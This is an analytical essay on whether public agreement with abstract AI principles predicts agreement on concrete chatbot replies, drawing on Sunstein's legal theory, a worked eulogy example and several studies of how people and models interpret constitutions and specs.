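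Some people may agree with a principle without having any particular interpretation of it in mind. The political scientist Philip Converse found long ago that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this finding to AI principles. It suggests checking whether people support "AI should be honest" as much as "AI should not deceive users". The statements aren't quite equivalent, since a chatbot can withhold its opinion without deceiving anyone, but a large gap in support would suggest that many answers depended on the wording.

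### Sharing a principle or sharing a verdict

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) calls an agreement incompletely theorized when people agree at one level of abstraction and leave another unsettled. They may accept an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disputing what it protects, or accept a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right. He thinks the first kind of agreement is crucial for making a constitution and the second is crucial for living under one.

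A person's choice between two chatbot replies may not reveal the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely asked what this meant, and a rater preferred the longer one. The rater explained in writing that the other reply seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Someone who valued detail would have made the same choice, but the two people would disagree if the longer reply were also the ruder one.

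Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people in legal disputes disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. They agree on who wins the case and give only a narrow explanation. The Meaning Alignment Institute did the opposite in its 2023 trial, moving from exact replies to "a slightly more abstract question".

Both approaches produce agreement by leaving out the disputed part. Judges who agree on the outcome have decided the case, even if they never agree on a theory, but participants who agree on what matters to the girl still have to choose what to tell her.

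### Honesty, kindness and a eulogy

Suppose that the night before her father's funeral, a user asks a chatbot whether the eulogy she has written is good. The eulogy is moving, but the middle is much too long. Reply A tells her so bluntly. Reply B praises the eulogy and doesn't mention the length.

Nora and Sam both think a chatbot should be honest and kind. They also agree on how honest and how kind each reply is, on a scale from 0 to 10. But Nora gives honesty 70% of the weight and Sam gives it 30%.

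| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Nora's score | Sam's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt criticism) | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| B (praise only) | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Nora wants reply A and Sam wants reply B. Anyone who gives honesty more than about 45% of the weight will side with Nora. A vote on "be honest" and "be kind" would show unanimous support for both principles but would not reveal their disagreement over the replies.

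The organisers of the moral graph could reasonably answer that a value balancing honesty with kindness might lead to a third reply, which praises the best passage and offers to help shorten the rest. If that reply scored 8 for both honesty and kindness, Nora and Sam would both prefer it. Such a reply often exists, and looking for it is more useful than arguing about weights. It is harder to find when the user wants a yes or no, for instance about whether she sings well enough to audition.

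Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, estimated how often principles conflict. They took the 21 seed statements from the vote on Anthropic's chatbot and two large collections of paired replies that people had already compared. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which reply each statement favoured. In 15 to 20% of pairs, some statements favoured one reply and some favoured the other. In the rest, the statements favoured the same reply or neither. Ranking the principles therefore matters in a minority of cases, though divisive messages are probably overrepresented among them.

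Even when the statements that applied all favoured one reply, people had chosen the other reply 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in a second. This suggests that a list of sensible principles leaves out some of what decides people's choices. The figures don't show anyone breaking a rule they accept, because these people weren't trying to follow the 21 statements and GPT-4o may have misread some of the statements.

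### How specific the values cards are

Klingefjord and colleagues make a similar complaint about public constitutions. They call some of the statements from the public process, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", vague aspirations, and say that the comments that rise to the top on Polis are often "vague or vapid". They argue that the moral graph is more specific because its arrows have contexts attached and its cards include attentional policies.

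They illustrate the difference with a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. One of the researchers wrote the parent's messages, and GPT-4 answered using cards from the graph. For comparison, they had Anthropic's Claude 2.1 pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. One principle it picked was to prefer the response most supportive of "life, liberty, and personal security", which is little help to a parent whose son is bored in school. The cards clearly give more guidance in this conversation. But it is only one conversation, and it doesn't test the public's constitution, because the principles came from the one Anthropic's staff had written.

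The cards are more specific than an instruction to do the right thing and more general than a reply. Klingefjord and colleagues say that, because a language model writes the cards, they can adjust how specific the cards are so that the values apply to new situations. But a card general enough to suit questions about both the Capitol riot and abortion probably can't settle much about either.

The most direct test would be to check whether people who endorse the same card prefer the same reply, but neither the 2023 report nor the paper includes this test. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges that people who endorse the cards may not endorse a model trained on them.

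Researchers could take people who endorsed the card about finding someone with more life experience and show them two replies that both follow it, one referring the girl to her pastor and the other to a doctor. If 80% of them chose the same reply, two of them picked at random would agree 68% of the time. If people who hadn't endorsed the card split 60 to 40, the figure for them would be 52%, so the card would have raised agreement by 16 percentage points. If the two figures were equal, the card would not have helped settle that choice, however many people had endorsed it.

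### How well people's principles predict their choices

The closest large body of evidence concerns whether people's stated priorities match their own ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people in 35 countries. Each person first rated the importance of qualities such as being factual, safe or creative, then wrote opening messages to chatbots, about a third of them on controversial topics, and rated up to four replies to each message. The data included 29,347 replies from 21 models.

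Almost everyone thought replies should be helpful and factual, and these qualities had average importance ratings of about 90 out of 100. Reflecting the person's own values had an average rating of only 54, and opinions on it varied much more.

People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give higher ratings to replies with more of the text features matched to it, such as numbers and names for factuality. The average effect was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Length had a much larger effect, although the survey had never mentioned it. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, and the effect was larger on controversial topics.

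However, people did favour models that other participants had found strong on the qualities they prioritised, with an average effect of 0.93 points. Part of the problem was therefore that the text features measured those qualities badly. For example, people didn't find replies full of numbers noticeably more factual. Knowing someone's priorities was little help in predicting which features of a reply would satisfy them.

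Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. This supports the organisers' belief that concrete criteria guide a chatbot better than abstract ones, although a request for brevity is much easier to apply than anything on a values card. Even Hitzig and colleagues' criteria, which participants rated for particular prompts, predicted individual choices only modestly.

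Chen and colleagues' data can't show whether two people with the same priorities want the same reply, because participants wrote their own messages and so rated different replies. But the data suggest that even one person's principles only weakly predict their choices.

People may also think about different things when they state principles than when they judge replies. Bell and colleagues compared general statements about how AI should behave with another group's reasons for preferring particular replies. The statements dealt much more with fairness, safety and tone, while the reasons mostly concerned whether the reply answered the question directly. Bell and colleagues think this is partly because chatbots already follow many of the safety principles, so violations rarely come up. If so, people may care about these principles even though they rarely affect which reply people prefer.

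### How models read the same principles

Even when people agree on principles, the same public vote can produce different chatbots if the models used in training apply those principles differently.

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a story that makes teenage shoplifting exciting and leaves out any moral. Twelve models from four companies answered, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult, this rate is a poor guide to how often models diverge in ordinary use.

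They also gave three models OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether each of 5,000 responses complied with it. Pairs of models agreed 68 to 77% of the time. The pair that agreed most often would have agreed about 54% of the time by chance, given how many responses each flagged. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet found that leaving out well-established science violated the requirement to be accurate. People could easily disagree on the same question.

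He and colleagues had five smaller open models judge replies from real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Dissent can be this frequent even when the models mostly agree, because one dissenter in five is enough. If each model independently gave the more common answer 87% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the conversations. The rate exceeded 85% for a rule about recognising universal equality, perhaps because the models couldn't tell what it required in conversations that had nothing to do with equality. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules.

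Some of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) found that two different models agreed 73% of the time on which reply a principle favoured, but a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time when asked again. The choice of model therefore accounts for about 8 percentage points of the disagreement. The way the principles are combined also matters, since asking a model to apply the whole list at once gave the same answer as counting one vote per principle in only 73% of cases.

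Models' stated priorities can also be a poor guide to their choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rank 16 values and compared their answers with the rankings implied by their decisions in dilemmas. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.32. With so few values, neither is clearly different from zero. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but first in their decisions.

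These figures don't measure disagreement among people. Agreement among models also wouldn't show that people interpret a principle the same way, because models draw on a narrower range of values than people do.

### Longer rules and decided cases

One possible remedy is to write more detailed rules. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, did this at the technology company Cisco for three kinds of harmful content. Their document on harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. In tests on real ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the full document reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

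People found the documents harder to apply. Three people and three models used them to judge whether users in 392 test conversations were trying to cause or obtain harm. The table shows how often each trio failed to agree unanimously, per 1,000 conversations:

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

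On non-violent crime, the broadest category, people given the same detailed text still disagreed in three cases out of ten. Berlin and Swanda attribute many of the errors to people relying on intuition or putting a conversation in a neighbouring category. The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the team had revised the documents to fix passages that models interpreted differently. Sorting harmful content is also a different task from choosing good advice, so the rates may not apply to a case like the girl's.

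Detailed rules also bring out some disagreements earlier, when people write the rules rather than when they apply them. Cisco's older documents contradicted one another on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, and the team had to debate the question and decide. A public process would have to put such rulings to a vote, and they would probably get less support than a general rule against harassment. The vote would at least show where people disagree before a model decides such cases for them.

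*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing a constitution with human decisions on particular cases from varied contexts and cultures, to show what its principles mean. This is close to Sunstein's advice to move towards particulars. Applied to the abortion message, this approach would have participants choose between complete replies as well as between values. If Republicans and Democrats chose the same reply, a developer could use it even if the two groups gave different reasons.
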